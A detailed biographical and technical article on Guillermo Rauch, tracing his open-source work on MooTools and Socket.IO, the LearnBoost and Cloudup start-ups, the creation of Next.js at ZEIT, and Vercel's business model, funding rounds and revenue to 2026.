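# Guillermo Rauch: from Socket.IO and Next.js to chief executive of Vercel

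## Early open-source work, Socket.IO and the first start-ups, to 2015

Guillermo Rauch is an Argentine programmer and the chief executive of Vercel, a company that hosts websites and sells tools for building them. He wrote Socket.IO, a library for live communication over the web, and led the creation of Next.js, a popular web framework.

A browser, such as Chrome or Safari, is a program on the user's device that fetches web pages from a server and displays them. A server is a computer elsewhere that holds the site's data and responds to requests over the internet. Pages are sent as HTML, a text format that marks out headings, paragraphs, links and images. JavaScript is the programming language that browsers run. It can change a page after it has loaded, for example by opening a menu or flagging a mistake in a form, without fetching a new page from the server. Until the end of the 2000s, most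 programmers wrote the server's half of a site in another language, often PHP. Node.js, which appeared in 2009, runs JavaScript on servers as well.

Few programmers write all their code themselves. A library is reusable code that a program calls for a particular task, such as drawing a chart. A framework also sets the structure of the whole program, and the programmer fills in the parts. Many libraries and frameworks are open source, meaning that anyone may read, use and change the code under a public licence. Outsiders send in corrections and additions, and a small group of core developers decides what to accept.

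### Lanús, MooTools and the move abroad

Rauch grew up in Lanús, just outside Buenos Aires. His family got a computer when he was about seven, and he told Cromwell, in *Between the Wires*, that he still remembered Windows 95 starting up on it. His father challenged him and his brother to find out what they could install on it and whether they could hack it, according to First Round Review's *Vercel’s Path to Product-Market Fit*. Rauch's first project was to replace Windows with Linux, a free operating system that was then hard to set up. Strangers in online forums helped him. Much of the documentation was only in English, so he learned to read English from it.

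He first used the command line on Linux, where he could write a file, run one command and have a working program. PHP gave him access to large open-source projects by far more experienced people, and he could alter their code and see the effect at once. He was soon earning money from programming, with freelance web jobs for US dollars at 11, according to the chapter list of a 2025 interview archived at tweets.vercel.fyi.

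Rauch came to JavaScript while building a music catalogue, a page of rows with buttons to inspect, edit or remove each entry. He wanted the "remove" button to delete its row without reloading the whole page, and he did this with a hidden frame, an invisible second page inside the first that could exchange data with the server. He later learned that this was a hack, and his search for something better led him to MooTools, a collection of JavaScript code for people who already knew the language. It had ready-made functions for animating parts of a page, sending requests in the background and handling differences between browsers. Its developers called it a framework, though a page could use its functions individually, like those of a library.

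Rauch became a core developer of MooTools at 16. At the same age, according to the newsletter Refactoring, he first gained recognition abroad when a popular blog featured his open-source project "fancy menu". His largest contribution came a few years later with the MooTools Forge, an add-on catalogue that he developed and maintained, which he announced in *The Official MooTools Plugins Repository Is Here!* (Rauch, 2009). Until then, anyone looking for a slideshow, for example, faced thousands of search results, some without a demonstration and some on sites that were down. The Forge put each add-on's demonstration, download and instructions on one page. Developers published add-ons by storing their code on GitHub, the code-hosting site, and clicking a button, a process similar to the one Vercel would later sell.

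Rauch also left Argentina through his work on MooTools. A Swiss start-up used it for all its front-end code, the part of an application that users see. Aaron Newton, another core developer, was consulting for the firm and recommended Rauch, and the firm flew him over a week later. Its chief executive met him at the train station and wondered whether this kid was lost. Rauch never finished secondary school; the Argentine newspaper El Cronista reported in mid-2021 that he had yet to pass history and Portuguese. He moved to California when the Swiss firm opened an office in San Francisco. In *Guillermo Rauch at Founders in Arms Live* (2026), he told Akhund and Suri that he had come to Silicon Valley to work for someone else's start-up and found that he did not love having a boss.

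Sources disagree about when he arrived. First Round Review gives the year as 2006 and his age as 18, but these cannot both be right, because El Cronista gave his age as 30 in mid-2021, which means he was about 15 in 2006. The First Round article mentions 2006 alongside the launch of Amazon's cloud service, so that may be the year of the launch rather than of his arrival. In *About*, a page on his own site, Rauch wrote that he took his first full-time job at 18 and moved to San Francisco, without mentioning Switzerland. EY's *Guillermo Rauch*, a profile of him as a 2025 award finalist, gives his age at the move as 19, and El Cronista gives it as 20. He told Cromwell that the Swiss job came the year after he joined the MooTools core team, when he would have been about 17.

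Press reports from 2010 place the headquarters of the company Rauch co-founded at Pier 38 in San Francisco by late July of that year, when he was 19 or had just turned 20. A move there at 18 or 19, between mid-2008 and mid-2010 and after a spell in Switzerland, fits nearly all the evidence. This timing makes a move at 20 very unlikely and rules out 2006.

### Socket.IO

Rauch had long wanted an easy way to push data from a server to a browser, and he created the first version of Socket.IO shortly after Node.js came out, as he recalled in *Introducing Socket.IO 1.0*. It existed by August 2010, when he discussed it on the Changelog podcast.

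On the web, the browser normally sends a request and the server returns a response. This works well for documents but poorly for chat or live scores, because the server cannot start an exchange and has to hold each new message until the browser makes another request. Requests can also be slow. In a conference talk, *The realtime web*, Rauch (2012) went through the timeline of a single request, beginning with the lookup that turns a site's name into a numerical address, which moves very little data but can take a long time.

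The crude remedy is polling, in which each browser sends a request at fixed intervals to check for updates. If 1,000 people have a page open and each browser checks every five seconds, the server handles 200 requests a second, even when nothing has changed. Users still get updates late, by two and a half seconds on average and five at worst. Checking every second cuts the average delay to half a second but raises the load to 1,000 requests a second.

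Long polling improves on the same idea. The server leaves each request unanswered until it has something to send, and the browser opens a new request as soon as the response arrives. This takes few requests when updates are rare but many when they are frequent, since every batch of updates needs another full request.

A WebSocket avoids this repetition. The browser first sends an ordinary request to switch to a different protocol. If the server accepts, the connection stays open and either side can send a message at any time. The server now keeps 1,000 connections open for the 1,000 users, but they carry almost no traffic until there is news, when it sends each user a short message.

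In 2010 WebSocket was still being standardized, and many browsers lacked it. Socket.IO let programmers write the same code whether or not a browser supported it. Netherland's early notice, *Socket.IO*, listed the methods the library could use instead, among them polling, a one-way stream from the server, and the "forever iframe", a hidden frame whose page never finishes loading because the server keeps adding to it. The library could also use Flash, a plug-in common at the time. Rauch told a conference that year that he wanted to do for real-time communication what frameworks had done for Ajax, the technique of making requests in the background of a page (*Guillermo Rauch on Socket.IO mission*).

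Socket.IO 1.0, which Rauch released in 2014, connects at once by ordinary requests, which nearly always work, then tests whether a WebSocket gets through and upgrades the connection if it does. Trying WebSocket first would make users whose connections fail wait for the fallback, and Rauch reasoned that even a browser that supports WebSocket may fail to connect with it. He moved this logic into a separate module, Engine.IO, which left the Socket.IO server at 1,234 lines of code and the browser part at 976.

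That left Socket.IO itself as mostly a system of named events. In a chat room, for example, when Ana presses "send", her browser emits an event that the programmer has named "message", with her text attached. The programmer has also written a function that the server runs whenever a "message" event arrives. It might check the text and then emit "message" to everyone in the room, where a matching function in each browser adds the line to the page. The commands are the same in both directions, and nothing in the code refers to polling or WebSockets. In Software Engineering Daily's *Socket.IO and Realtime Applications with Guillermo Rauch* (2016), Rauch said he had chosen events because they gave "a very nice organization over persistent connections".

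From version 1.0, programmers could put images and other binary data, not just text, anywhere inside a Socket.IO event. Rauch tested the feature with a copy of Windows XP running on a server, which visitors to a web page controlled in turns of 15 seconds. Sending the whole screen each time would have been slow, so the server sent only the rectangles that had changed, each with its position and size. The same release made it simpler to spread users over several servers. Operators directed each user's requests to the same server, and Redis, a fast data store, relayed events between servers.

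Rauch credited a new core team of Tony Kovanen, Kevin Roark and Roman Shtylman with much of Socket.IO 1.0. Damien Arrachequesne develops the library today, and version 4.8.3 came out in March 2026. Rauch says its underlying engine powers live syncing in the note-taking application Notion and powered the first trading product of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase.

### LearnBoost

While Socket.IO was spreading, Rauch was chief technology officer of LearnBoost, which made an online gradebook for schoolteachers. Its chief executive, Rafael Corrales, co-founded it while at Harvard Business School (Mead, 2011, *Rafael Corrales, Co-founder, LearnBoost*). The third founder, Thianh Lu, worked on design.

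Accounts differ on who founded LearnBoost. EdSurge's *LearnBoost Founder Steps Down* (2013) called Corrales the original founder and said he had recruited Rauch and Lu as cofounders. Alex (2024), in *History of Vercel (2/7). LearnBoost. A leading tech company*, describes something closer to a merger. In that version, Corrales had paid two contractors to build a prototype, while Rauch and Lu were working on their own education project at Dogpatch Labs, a shared office for start-ups in San Francisco. Acquaintances of Corrales read about the pair on a blog and told him, and a meeting planned for 15 minutes lasted several hours. Alex was writing more than a decade after the events, but the account is specific and would explain why Rauch, talking to Cromwell, called LearnBoost his own first start-up.

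Xconomy's *LearnBoost Bets on Better Tools for Teachers* (2010) named four venture capital firms as investors, Atlas, Bessemer, Charles River and RRE, along with individual backers such as Naval Ravikant. The round came to $975,000, small for so many firms. Alex records a further $1.9 million in May 2011. LearnBoost had a team of six at launch. It planned to give teachers the gradebook free and later sell schools advanced features on top of a full records system. Xconomy found that the established product, Pearson's PowerSchool, could cost a school of 1,500 students about $45,000 to install and $7,000 a year after that. Another free gradebook, Engrade, already had more than 250,000 users.

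Programmers knew LearnBoost better for its code than for its gradebook. The founders had started with a different language on the server and JavaScript in the browser, but when Node.js came out they decided to write everything in JavaScript. That meant relying on tools that other people were still developing, such as the earliest versions of Express, a framework for Node.js servers. When a tool was not good enough, the team wrote its own and released it as open source. The company also hired some of the people who made these projects, so the releases helped it find staff. Rauch says the company made critical contributions to projects including Express, Connect, Jade and Stylus.

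Mongoose, a library for the database MongoDB, dates from the same period. MongoDB stores records as documents, which by default need not have the same fields. Mongoose lets a programmer declare what a record should contain, such as a name and a list of grades for a student, and checks the data before saving it. Rauch's site describes him as its author, but QCon's *Guillermo Rauch, CTO of LearnBoost*, a conference page from 2012, calls him "co-author", which is probably fairer. Also in 2012, Wiley published his book *Smashing Node.js*, an early guide to writing JavaScript for both server and browser.

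Rauch came to think he had been building the wrong product. He had left school early and taught himself nearly everything online, but was making software for the classroom. He told Cromwell that it "didn't really embody" the way he had built his own career, and that he should have made something to help people learn as he had, with quick feedback and some thought to how they would earn a living from it. He also faulted the team's approach of asking teachers what they thought of a seating chart, because he believed the best start-ups propose a new way of doing things and take the risk.

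### Cloudup and the sale to Automattic

In March 2013 Corrales stepped down to join Charles River Ventures, one of LearnBoost's investors, but kept a seat on the board. Lu became chief executive. Within months the team had changed its name and its main product. The change made employees uncomfortable because, as Rauch remembered it, they had liked their work and thought it was going well.

Rauch had noticed that teachers were using LearnBoost's file sharing to send each other lesson plans, so the team built a new product, Cloudup, around that feature. A user dropped a file into the browser and got back a link to share. Levine, in *WordPress Gets File Sharing, Collaboration Features with Cloudup Acquisition*, described how several files together formed a "stream", which showed its contents where a folder would have hidden them. Recipients could start looking before the upload finished. Cloudup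 also had a desktop version, and if someone dropped in a folder of HTML files, it served them as a working website. Rauch has called Cloudup an early inspiration for Vercel.

According to EdSurge (2013), Cloudup opened a test version in June 2013 and had 10,000 users when Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, bought it that September, less than three months after the change of name. Matt Mullenweg, a founder of WordPress, wrote on his site ma.tt that the service was not yet open to the public and offered his readers a couple of hundred invitations. Silicon UK's *WordPress.Com Owner Automattic Buys Sharing Platform Cloudup* called it Automattic's biggest acquisition to date, but the companies did not release the terms, so the amount Rauch made from the sale is not publicly known.

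Automattic wanted Cloudup to replace the WordPress.com media library, where bloggers keep their pictures and videos, and wanted the team to rebuild the post editor so that several people could work on one text at once. Brooke, reporting the sale for TechCrunch, described Cloudup as an offshoot of LearnBoost with the same team and investors. The sale also included the gradebook. Lu promised its users "business as usual", and by Alex's account the gradebook lasted until 2019.

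Later accounts tend to treat LearnBoost and Cloudup as one product. First Round Review says Rauch founded Cloudup, his first start-up, in 2010, and later explains that it began as an education platform. Rauch's own site also calls Cloudup his first company. This is defensible as shorthand, since both products had the same team and investors, but the 2010 date belongs to LearnBoost. The Cloudup name was less than three months old when Automattic bought it, and Rauch spent most of the "few years of iterating, pivoting" he described to Akhund and Suri selling software to schools.

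Rauch stayed at Automattic for about two years. He finished Socket.IO 1.0 there, set out his principles for web applications in a November 2014 essay, and grew frustrated with how hard it was to put anything new online. He left in November 2015.

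## ZEIT and the creation of Next.js, 2015 to 2020

### The 2014 essay

Automattic had spent millions of dollars learning to host one application, WordPress.com, and Rauch found that adding anything new beside it was very slow. The site was a monolith, a single code base in which the program and its database depended closely on each other. A developer who wanted to try a new framework had to fit it into everything already there. Rauch told First Round Review that nearly the whole industry built software this way at the time.

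While he was there he also wrote down what he thought a good web application should do. Rauch (2014), in *7 Principles of Rich Web Applications*, an essay that grew out of a conference talk in Brazil, gave this list:

- Send pages with their content already in them.
- Respond to the user at once. Gmail, for example, removes an archived email from the list before the server has confirmed the change.
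- Update the page when the data behind it changes.
- Manage the exchange of data with the server, for instance by keeping what a user enters while the connection is down and sending it later.
- Keep the back button working, and make it fast.
- Send new code to pages that are already open, since a tab may stay open for days.
- Predict what the user will do, for instance by fetching a page when the pointer rests on its link.

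The first principle shaped Next.js the most. Its original heading was "Server rendered pages are not optional", as quoted nine days later in *7 Principles of Rich Web Applications* (Bramus, 2014). Rauch afterwards changed "server rendered" to "pre-rendered" to include pages built before anyone requests them.

His case rested on distance. Light in a glass fibre covers about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a signal needs at least 43 milliseconds to travel the 4,320 kilometres from Stanford to Boston and return. He cited a measured time of 85 milliseconds. Connections will carry more data each year, but the minimum travel time will stay the same, so a fast site has to make fewer round trips. On a new connection, the server also sends only a small amount of data at first and waits for the browser to confirm it before sending more, so a large script can take several round trips to arrive. Rauch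 therefore wanted the first 14 kilobytes to contain something useful.

Rauch was arguing against the single-page application, in which the server always returns the same nearly empty page and JavaScript in the browser fills it in. Its defenders said the extra trips to the server were needed only once, because the browser keeps a copy of the script. Rauch answered that the browser still has to read and run the script on every load, which on some phones took hundreds of milliseconds for a single common library. He still wanted to keep client-side code. Five of his seven principles are hard to follow without it, and he called the choice between server rendering and single-page applications a false one.

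Rauch presented these ideas at one conference after another. In Unusual Ventures' *How Vercel found product-market fit* (2023), he recalled deciding that talks would never be enough and that developers needed a tool that did the work for them.

### ZEIT and the "now" command

Rauch wrote in *2016 in Review* (2017) that he started ZEIT in November 2015 with his friends Tony Kovanen and Naoyuki Kanezawa. Kovanen, who became chief technology officer, had worked with him at Automattic, and Kanezawa had been one of the main developers of Socket.IO (Alex, 2024, *History of Vercel 2015–2020 (6/7). Zeit and Next.js*). According to First Round Review, Rauch was still looking for his two co-founders while he planned the first prototype, which he gave himself three months to build, so he may have spent the first few weeks alone.

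ZEIT's first product, Now, came out in April 2016. A developer opened the folder that held a Node.js program and typed "now". The folder needed only a short file listing the program's libraries and the command to start it. In the example on the product page, *𝚫 now*, the tool returned a web address after 440 milliseconds and copied it to the clipboard. The 1.38 megabytes of files took 5.7 seconds to upload, and anyone who opened the address early could watch the files arrive and the program start. Now provided a link in much the same way as Cloudup had, but it ran programs instead of serving finished files.

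Every deployment got a new address, and earlier deployments stayed online. To release a version, the developer pointed the site's permanent name at it. Willison (2018) noted on his blog that a team could automatically publish a separate copy of every proposed change, so that colleagues could try the change before accepting it.

The Next Web's *This awesome service offers instant deploys of any Node app* (2016) reported that Now was free for up to 20 deployments or one gigabyte of traffic a month. For $14.99 a month, customers got 1,000 deployments and 50 gigabytes. Users of the free plan could not hide their source code, which anyone could read by adding a few characters to the address. ZEIT's *now cli* credits the command-line tool to Leo Lamprecht and Olli Vanhoja as well as the three founders.

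The page advertising Now opened with a demonstration of a terminal, the window where developers type commands, built entirely with web technology. Rauch liked the demonstration enough to turn it into a real terminal, Hyper, in about two weeks. He told Cromwell that Hyper had 50 outside contributors and 100 plug-ins a week after its release.

### From N4 to Next.js

Rauch wanted to build ZEIT's website with the methods that large companies used. He spent weeks setting up servers for one page, using Kubernetes, an open-source system from Google for running programs across many machines.

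Building the page itself was also slow. Rauch had chosen React, an open-source library from Facebook. A React program consists of components, which are functions that take data and return a piece of the page, such as a list of orders. Facebook had made React for parts of existing pages, like the chat box and the news feed, but Rauch wanted to build whole pages with it. In *Smashing Podcast Episode 23 With Guillermo Rauch* (McLellan, 2020), he compared React to an engine that Facebook had given away without the car. React had no built-in way to move between pages or fetch their data. Developers also had to configure one tool to translate their code for older browsers and another to bundle it into files.

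ZEIT also needed a web application where Now customers could follow their deployments and read their programs' logs. The team built a framework for its own use and called it N4. After about six months, Rauch decided that it was too good to keep private, and ZEIT released it as Next.js on 25 October 2016.

Next.js was small, at about 1,500 lines of code. In the readme, the introduction stored with the code, ZEIT (2016) named three influences: Rauch's essay, the ease of PHP, and react-page, an abandoned project by React's creator, Jordan Walke.

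Next.js has six listed authors, but not all of them worked on the first version. The December 2016 readme named four: Naoyuki Kanezawa, Tony Kovanen, Guillermo Rauch and Dan Zajdband, who worked outside ZEIT on a journalism project backed by Mozilla. The current readme, Vercel's *Next.js*, adds Tim Neutkens and Arunoda Susiripala and calls all six the "original co-authors". Susiripala told SurviveJS that he came across Next.js in late 2016 and later joined ZEIT to maintain it. In Welcome to the Jungle's *The One Who Got Hired to Work on Open Source*, Neutkens says ZEIT flew him to San Francisco for its first conference and Rauch offered him a job, which he turned down. He changed his mind six or seven months later, joined at the end of 2017, and maintained the framework more or less by himself for over a year. Both men came to the project later than "original" suggests, but Neutkens in particular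 did much to keep it going and became its lead maintainer.

To make a site with Next.js, a developer creates a folder called "pages" and puts a file in it for each page. The file about.js becomes the page at /about, so the developer doesn't have to maintain a separate list of addresses. PHP sites had long worked much like this. ZEIT's release announcement, *Next.js* (2016), stressed a second advantage, that each page loads only the code it uses. One team can add a heavy charting library to its page without slowing down the other teams' pages.

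### What happens when a page loads

Suppose a customer opens a shop's list of past orders, at an address ending in /orders. With client-side rendering, the browser makes three requests, and each has to wait for the one before:

1. It asks for the page and gets a nearly empty one that refers to a script.
2. It asks for the script and runs it.
3. The script asks for the customer's orders and, when they arrive, builds the list.

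With server-side rendering, the browser sends one request. The server looks up the orders, runs the React component that draws the list, and returns HTML with the orders already in it.

If every round trip takes 100 milliseconds and there are no other delays, the customer sees the orders after 300 milliseconds with client-side rendering and after 100 with server-side rendering. Client-side rendering takes only 200 milliseconds if the browser has kept the script from an earlier visit. Looking up the orders would add the same amount of time to both methods. In practice, a large script may need several round trips, which widens the gap, while a server close to the customer narrows it.

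The server-rendered page still needs JavaScript to make its buttons work. The customer may briefly see a button that does nothing, until the code arrives and React takes over the HTML already on the screen. After that, a Next.js site behaves like a single-page application. When the customer clicks a link, the browser fetches the code and data for the next page and swaps it in without a full reload.

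The developer writes one function to fetch a page's data, called getInitialProps in the first version. Next.js runs it on the server for the first page of a visit and in the browser for later ones. Next.js can also download the code for linked pages in the background, following the essay's advice to predict what the user will do. The data function doesn't run until the customer clicks, so these downloads put no load on the database. In the illustration, a click on such a link would require one trip of 100 milliseconds to fetch the data.

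### Static pages and the costs of server rendering

Next.js at first rendered every page on request, which repeated work unnecessarily for the many pages that are the same for every visitor. Later versions added static generation, which builds the HTML once, before the site goes online. A host can then store copies in many cities and send each visitor a nearby copy without running a program. By 2020, Rauch's rule for Next.js was that pages should be static whenever possible.

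Changing one static page can mean rebuilding them all. Rauch told McLellan that correcting a letter in a blog post would have required a build of five to ten minutes on his own company's site, and that he knew of a documentation site that took 40 minutes. Next.js 9.5, released in July 2020, could rebuild a single page when its content changed. Rauch expected sites to change their approach as they grew. A site might start as one static marketing page, then become a blog of a few thousand pages rebuilt one at a time. It might eventually become a newspaper with a vast number of pages that differ from reader to reader, which needs server rendering.

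Server rendering costs more to run than serving static files, which need little attention. A program that builds a page for each visitor uses computing time on every visit and needs more machines when traffic rises. Someone also has to decide which results to store and when to discard them, and have a replacement ready if a server fails. Rauch described this as more responsibility in exchange for more power. A slow database is also a bigger problem, because the visitor may see nothing until it responds. The 2014 essay already included a partial remedy, which was to send the outline of the page at once and fill in the slow parts afterwards.

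Code that runs both in the browser and on the server is also harder to write. In 2016, browser code could identify the browser from an object called "navigator", but Node.js had no such object, so server code had to get that information from the request. Even the short example in the Next.js readme had to check where it was running before it could identify the browser. Svelte's *Sapper*, which introduced a rival framework, praised Next.js for making it trivial to combine server rendering with separate code for each page, a task that the developers of a popular React library had given up on. It also listed flaws, including that Next.js treated every address as a page to be rendered in both places, although sites often need addresses that only the server handles, such as redirects.

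### The argument over client-side rendering

Client-side rendering was the more popular method in 2016, and a number of developers disliked Next.js, with good reason, for rendering pages on the server. Once a single-page application has loaded, it can respond to a click without waiting for the network, and ZEIT acknowledged in its announcement that this was why developers had adopted the approach. Some also preferred to keep server code and browser code in clearly separate programs, which they found easier to think about.

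Rauch based his reply on the research for his essay. He had taken apart the pages of Google, Amazon and Facebook and found that these companies did not leave rendering to the browser. He assumed they had good reasons, such as speed and scale. He repeated a figure he called a cliché, that each extra 100 milliseconds of load time cost Amazon about 1% of sales.

This argument works well for shops, newspapers and search engines, where many visitors arrive from a link, look at one page and may leave if it is slow. It is weaker for a tool that someone uses all day, because the first load is a tiny part of the experience. Rauch's company came to make the same distinction. He told McLellan in 2020 that its customer dashboard consisted of static outlines that JavaScript filled with data in the browser, which is close to what the critics had wanted.

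By March 2017, more than 110 people had contributed to Next.js and over 10,000 had starred it on GitHub, which is roughly like bookmarking it, according to ZEIT's *Next.js 2.0* (2017). ZEIT also wrote that 3.1 million developers had read the announcement, though that figure makes more sense as a count of page views. Rauch was wary of this kind of popularity because he already had a following from Socket.IO and Mongoose and knew that people would look at whatever he released.

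He put more trust in two messages from property websites. Right after the release, someone at Redfin wrote to him that they were building the same thing, and a week later someone at Trulia did too. Rauch concluded that the problem was real, since capable engineers at large businesses were already spending time on it. InfoQ's *Next.js Offers Simple Universal JavaScript Framework Based on React* (2016) independently supports this, naming Redfin's React Server and Walmart's Electrode as existing alternatives. Property sites and large shops have huge numbers of pages that people reach through search engines, so they had the most to gain from a fast first page. By 2020 Rauch was listing Trulia among the users of Next.js.

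For a couple of years, Rauch got what he called "competing signals" about Next.js. Some individual developers opposed it, while larger organizations were excited about it.

### From hosting everything to hosting the front end

ZEIT, meanwhile, was still trying to make its hosting service, Now, run every kind of program. The service had started with Node.js and, by Alex's account, came to support Go, PHP, Python and Rust. A program could run for as long as its owner liked and use more memory as it grew. The founder of a web agency who used the service in those years told Sacra, a research firm, that it had been more of a Docker deployment service. Docker is a standard way to package a program with everything it needs to run.

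This freedom made the service hard to automate. Rauch wanted one system to serve both a lone developer and the largest company without special work by his staff, which was difficult because ZEIT could not predict what a customer's program would do. Most of the demand, in any case, came from Next.js users who wanted somewhere to host their websites.

So ZEIT narrowed the service and moved to a serverless model, in which the host starts a program when a request comes in and decides how many copies to run, and the customer manages no machines. This was something of a reversal, since ZEIT had advised developers against Amazon's version of the idea in 2016. One of its reasons was that code written for one company's service would be hard to move to another. Rauch later called the serverless model one of the company's breakthroughs.

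ZEIT also stopped trying to host whole systems and concentrated on the front end. A shop could keep its stock records and payments on its existing machines and use ZEIT for the pages that customers saw. "We decided to build the frontend cloud," Rauch told First Round Review, "whereas, in the beginning, we were trying to build the cloud." He dates the company's rapid growth to 2019 and 2020. ZEIT became Vercel in 2020.

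## Vercel's business, funding and revenue, 2020 to 2026

On 21 April 2020 Rauch announced that ZEIT was now called Vercel and had raised $21 million. The company chose the name to evoke "versatile", "accelerate" and "excel", and kept a simpler version of ZEIT's triangle as its logo. Vercel said that more than 300,000 engineers and designers used its technology and 35,000 sites ran on Next.js, though in a press release the same day it put the number of sites at more than 30,000 (Vercel, 2020).

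The venture capital firms Accel and CRV led the investment. CRV, then called Charles River Ventures, had backed LearnBoost ten years earlier. Other investors included Naval Ravikant, who had also invested in LearnBoost, React creator Jordan Walke, and Nat Friedman, then the chief executive of GitHub. Dan Levine, a partner at Accel, described Vercel as "like AWS for the front end", referring to Amazon Web Services, which rents out computers and storage.

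In the announcement, the company promised developers the easiest way to put a "Jamstack" site online. Jamstack was then a fashionable term for sites made of pages built in advance, with JavaScript in the browser fetching any changing data from separate services. By December the company was instead calling Next.js a "hybrid" framework, for sites that mix pages built in advance with pages rendered on the server. This was closer to what Rauch had argued for since 2014.

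### How Vercel earns money

Next.js is free, and Vercel charges for hosting the sites that developers build with it. As it did when it was called ZEIT, the company creates a separate copy of the site, called a preview, for each change a team saves on GitHub or a similar service. Once the team accepts the change, Vercel publishes it from servers around the world, which were in 70 cities by mid-2021.

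Vercel is free for hobbyists. The Pro plan costs $20 a month for each team member, plus charges for computing time, data transfer and storage, according to Sacra's company profile, *Vercel*. A team of five therefore pays a fixed $100 a month, plus usage charges that rise with the site's traffic. Large companies buy an Enterprise plan, with features such as a single company login, a record of who changed what, and dedicated support.

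Rauch gave several reasons why a business would pay for Vercel. In VentureBeat's *Vercel picks up $40 million to advance React framework*, he said that it helps to develop the front end and back end separately, because the front end of most applications changes all the time while the back end rarely does. Companies could also find JavaScript programmers more easily than, say, Java programmers. Google was starting to count a site's speed in its search rankings, which gave shops a direct reason to care about speed. He later told VentureBeat that previews suited large organizations because managers could look at the work as soon as programmers started on it.

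Vercel rents most of the machines behind its service. According to Sacra, it is essentially a layer on top of AWS that makes Amazon's storage and computing easier to use. Some of what customers pay Vercel therefore goes to Amazon, which also competes with it for customers. Sacra expects better margins from v0, Vercel's AI tool for building applications, because with v0 Vercel sells its own software on top of the rented computing.

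### The dispute over lock-in

Next.js works on any server that runs Node.js, and its licence lets anyone host it. Critics have complained for years that some of its features are much easier to use on Vercel, and that a company that controls a framework and sells hosting for it has little reason to fix this. ZEIT made a similar complaint about Amazon in 2016.

One example is the ability to rebuild a single page, which Next.js 9.5 introduced. Suppose a newspaper runs its site on three servers of its own and an editor corrects a headline. The server that receives the update rebuilds the article and saves the new copy. The other two keep sending the old copy until it expires, so a reader who reloads the page may see the mistake again. To prevent this, the newspaper's programmers have to set up a store that all three servers share and connect Next.js to it. Vercel includes a shared store in its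 service.

Next.js lacked a documented way for rival hosts to adapt a finished build to their own systems, so their engineers had to study each release to see what had changed. Developers outside Vercel started an open-source project, OpenNext, to convert Next.js sites for Amazon's serverless service, and it later covered other hosts.

Vercel argues in its defence that customers can take their code elsewhere, because they write ordinary Next.js with few instructions specific to Vercel. The service works out from that code which servers and storage the site needs. The code can be moved, but the newspaper in the example would still have to build the shared store before it could leave.

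Vercel has since removed some of the obstacles to running Next.js on other hosts. Next.js 14.1, released in January 2024, made connecting to a shared store a stable feature and improved the instructions for people running their own servers. Next.js 16, released in October 2025, included an early version of a standard interface that lets any host adapt a build. In 2025 Vercel also bought NuxtLabs, the company behind the competing framework Nuxt, and promised to keep Nuxt under its open-source licence.

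Not every company that uses Next.js depends on Vercel to host it. Vercel (2025) named PayPal and Under Armour as well-known customers of its hosting platform, and listed Walmart, Nike and Target separately as companies that build with Next.js. Companies of that size can afford engineers to run the framework themselves, and running it on a single server poses little difficulty. Hosting it without Vercel is hardest for businesses with too much traffic for one server and too few engineers to manage several.

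Access IPOs' *Vercel IPO*, a guide for people hoping to buy the shares, advises readers to watch how many big companies use Next.js, because developers who get locked in provide steady revenue. Sacra sees Vercel's dependence on Next.js as a risk, since the company would suffer if developers moved to another framework.

### Funding rounds

Vercel raised money five more times by September 2025. Venture capitalists usually include the new money in a company's valuation, and the valuations below do so where Vercel specified this. Vercel did not announce a valuation for either 2020 round, so those two figures come from DefiLlama (2026), a data site.

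| Date | Amount | Lead investors | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | $21 million | Accel, CRV | about $96 million (DefiLlama) |
| December 2020 | $40 million | GV | about $447 million (DefiLlama) |
| June 2021 | $102 million | Bedrock Capital | $1.1 billion |
| November 2021 | $150 million | GGV Capital | $2.5 billion |
| May 2024 | $250 million | Accel | $3.25 billion |
| September 2025 | $300 million | Accel, GIC | $9.3 billion |

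The amounts add up to $863 million, matching Sacra's total. GV is Google's venture capital arm, and GIC is one of Singapore's sovereign wealth funds.

The first $21 million probably includes money that ZEIT had raised earlier. DefiLlama lists $4.99 million in November 2015, the month Rauch started the company, and a later investment of $16.03 million, which add up to about $21 million. Vercel gave its total funding as $61 million after the $40 million round in December 2020, so that total doesn't include any early investment beyond the $21 million.

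Vercel was still small when its valuation passed $1 billion. VentureBeat's *Vercel secures $102M to accelerate Next.js adoption* reported about 75 employees and 25,000 customers in June 2021. Five months later, Vercel announced another $150 million in funding at more than twice the valuation.

The valuation then grew much more slowly, rising 30% in the 30 months from November 2021 to May 2024, when investors were marking down technology companies generally. It rose 186% in the next 16 months. Existing shareholders gained less than the valuation did in the slower period. According to Access IPOs, the share price rose just 5%, from $69.57 in November 2021 to $73.27 in May 2024. A valuation is the share price multiplied by the number of shares, so these prices imply that the number of shares grew by nearly a quarter, partly because the company sold new shares to investors. By September 2025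 the share price had reached $200.85.

Alongside the 2025 round, Vercel arranged for some early investors and current and former employees to sell about $300 million of their shares. Bloomberg Law's *Vercel Notches $9.3 Billion Valuation in Latest AI Megaround* (2025) and Vercel's *Towards the AI Cloud* both reported this sale separately from the new investment. The money from such a sale goes to the sellers, not the company. A speaker biography from the HumanX conference credits Vercel with a "$600M Series F", apparently by adding the sale to the new investment.

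The round also made Rauch a billionaire, according to Forbes' *This Argentine Billionaire’s Startup Vercel Is One Of Claude Code’s Go-To Web* (2026). It was still Vercel's latest round in late November 2026. DefiLlama put the company's value at $10.67 billion by then, but that was the site's own estimate, not a price set in a funding round.

### Revenue

Vercel is private and does not publish accounts. Its executives have occasionally released revenue figures, and journalists and analysts have supplied others. All revenue figures below are annualized.

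| Date | Annualized revenue | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | $100 million | Company, through The Information |
| February 2025 | $172 million | Estimate by Sacra |
| May 2025 | $200 million | Company, through The Information |
| December 2025 | $305 million | Estimate by Sacra |
| February 2026 | $340 million | Company, through Forbes |
| October 2026 | $600 million | Press report by The Information |
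| November 2026 | $700 million | Estimate by Sacra |

Vercel has given its revenue using two different measures. Chief operating officer Jeanne DeWitt Grosser gave the $100 million and $200 million figures to the technology news site The Information as annual recurring revenue, which is meant to cover only income that customers are expected to keep paying. The $340 million figure is a recent period's revenue under American accounting rules, scaled up to a year. Nieva, who reported it for Forbes, wrote that it was 86% higher than a year earlier.

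That growth rate implies revenue of about $183 million in February 2025, so Sacra's estimate of $172 million for that month was about 6% too low. Sacra was less accurate on growth, which its profile puts at 112% for 2025, while Vercel reported 82% in September 2025 and 86% in February 2026.

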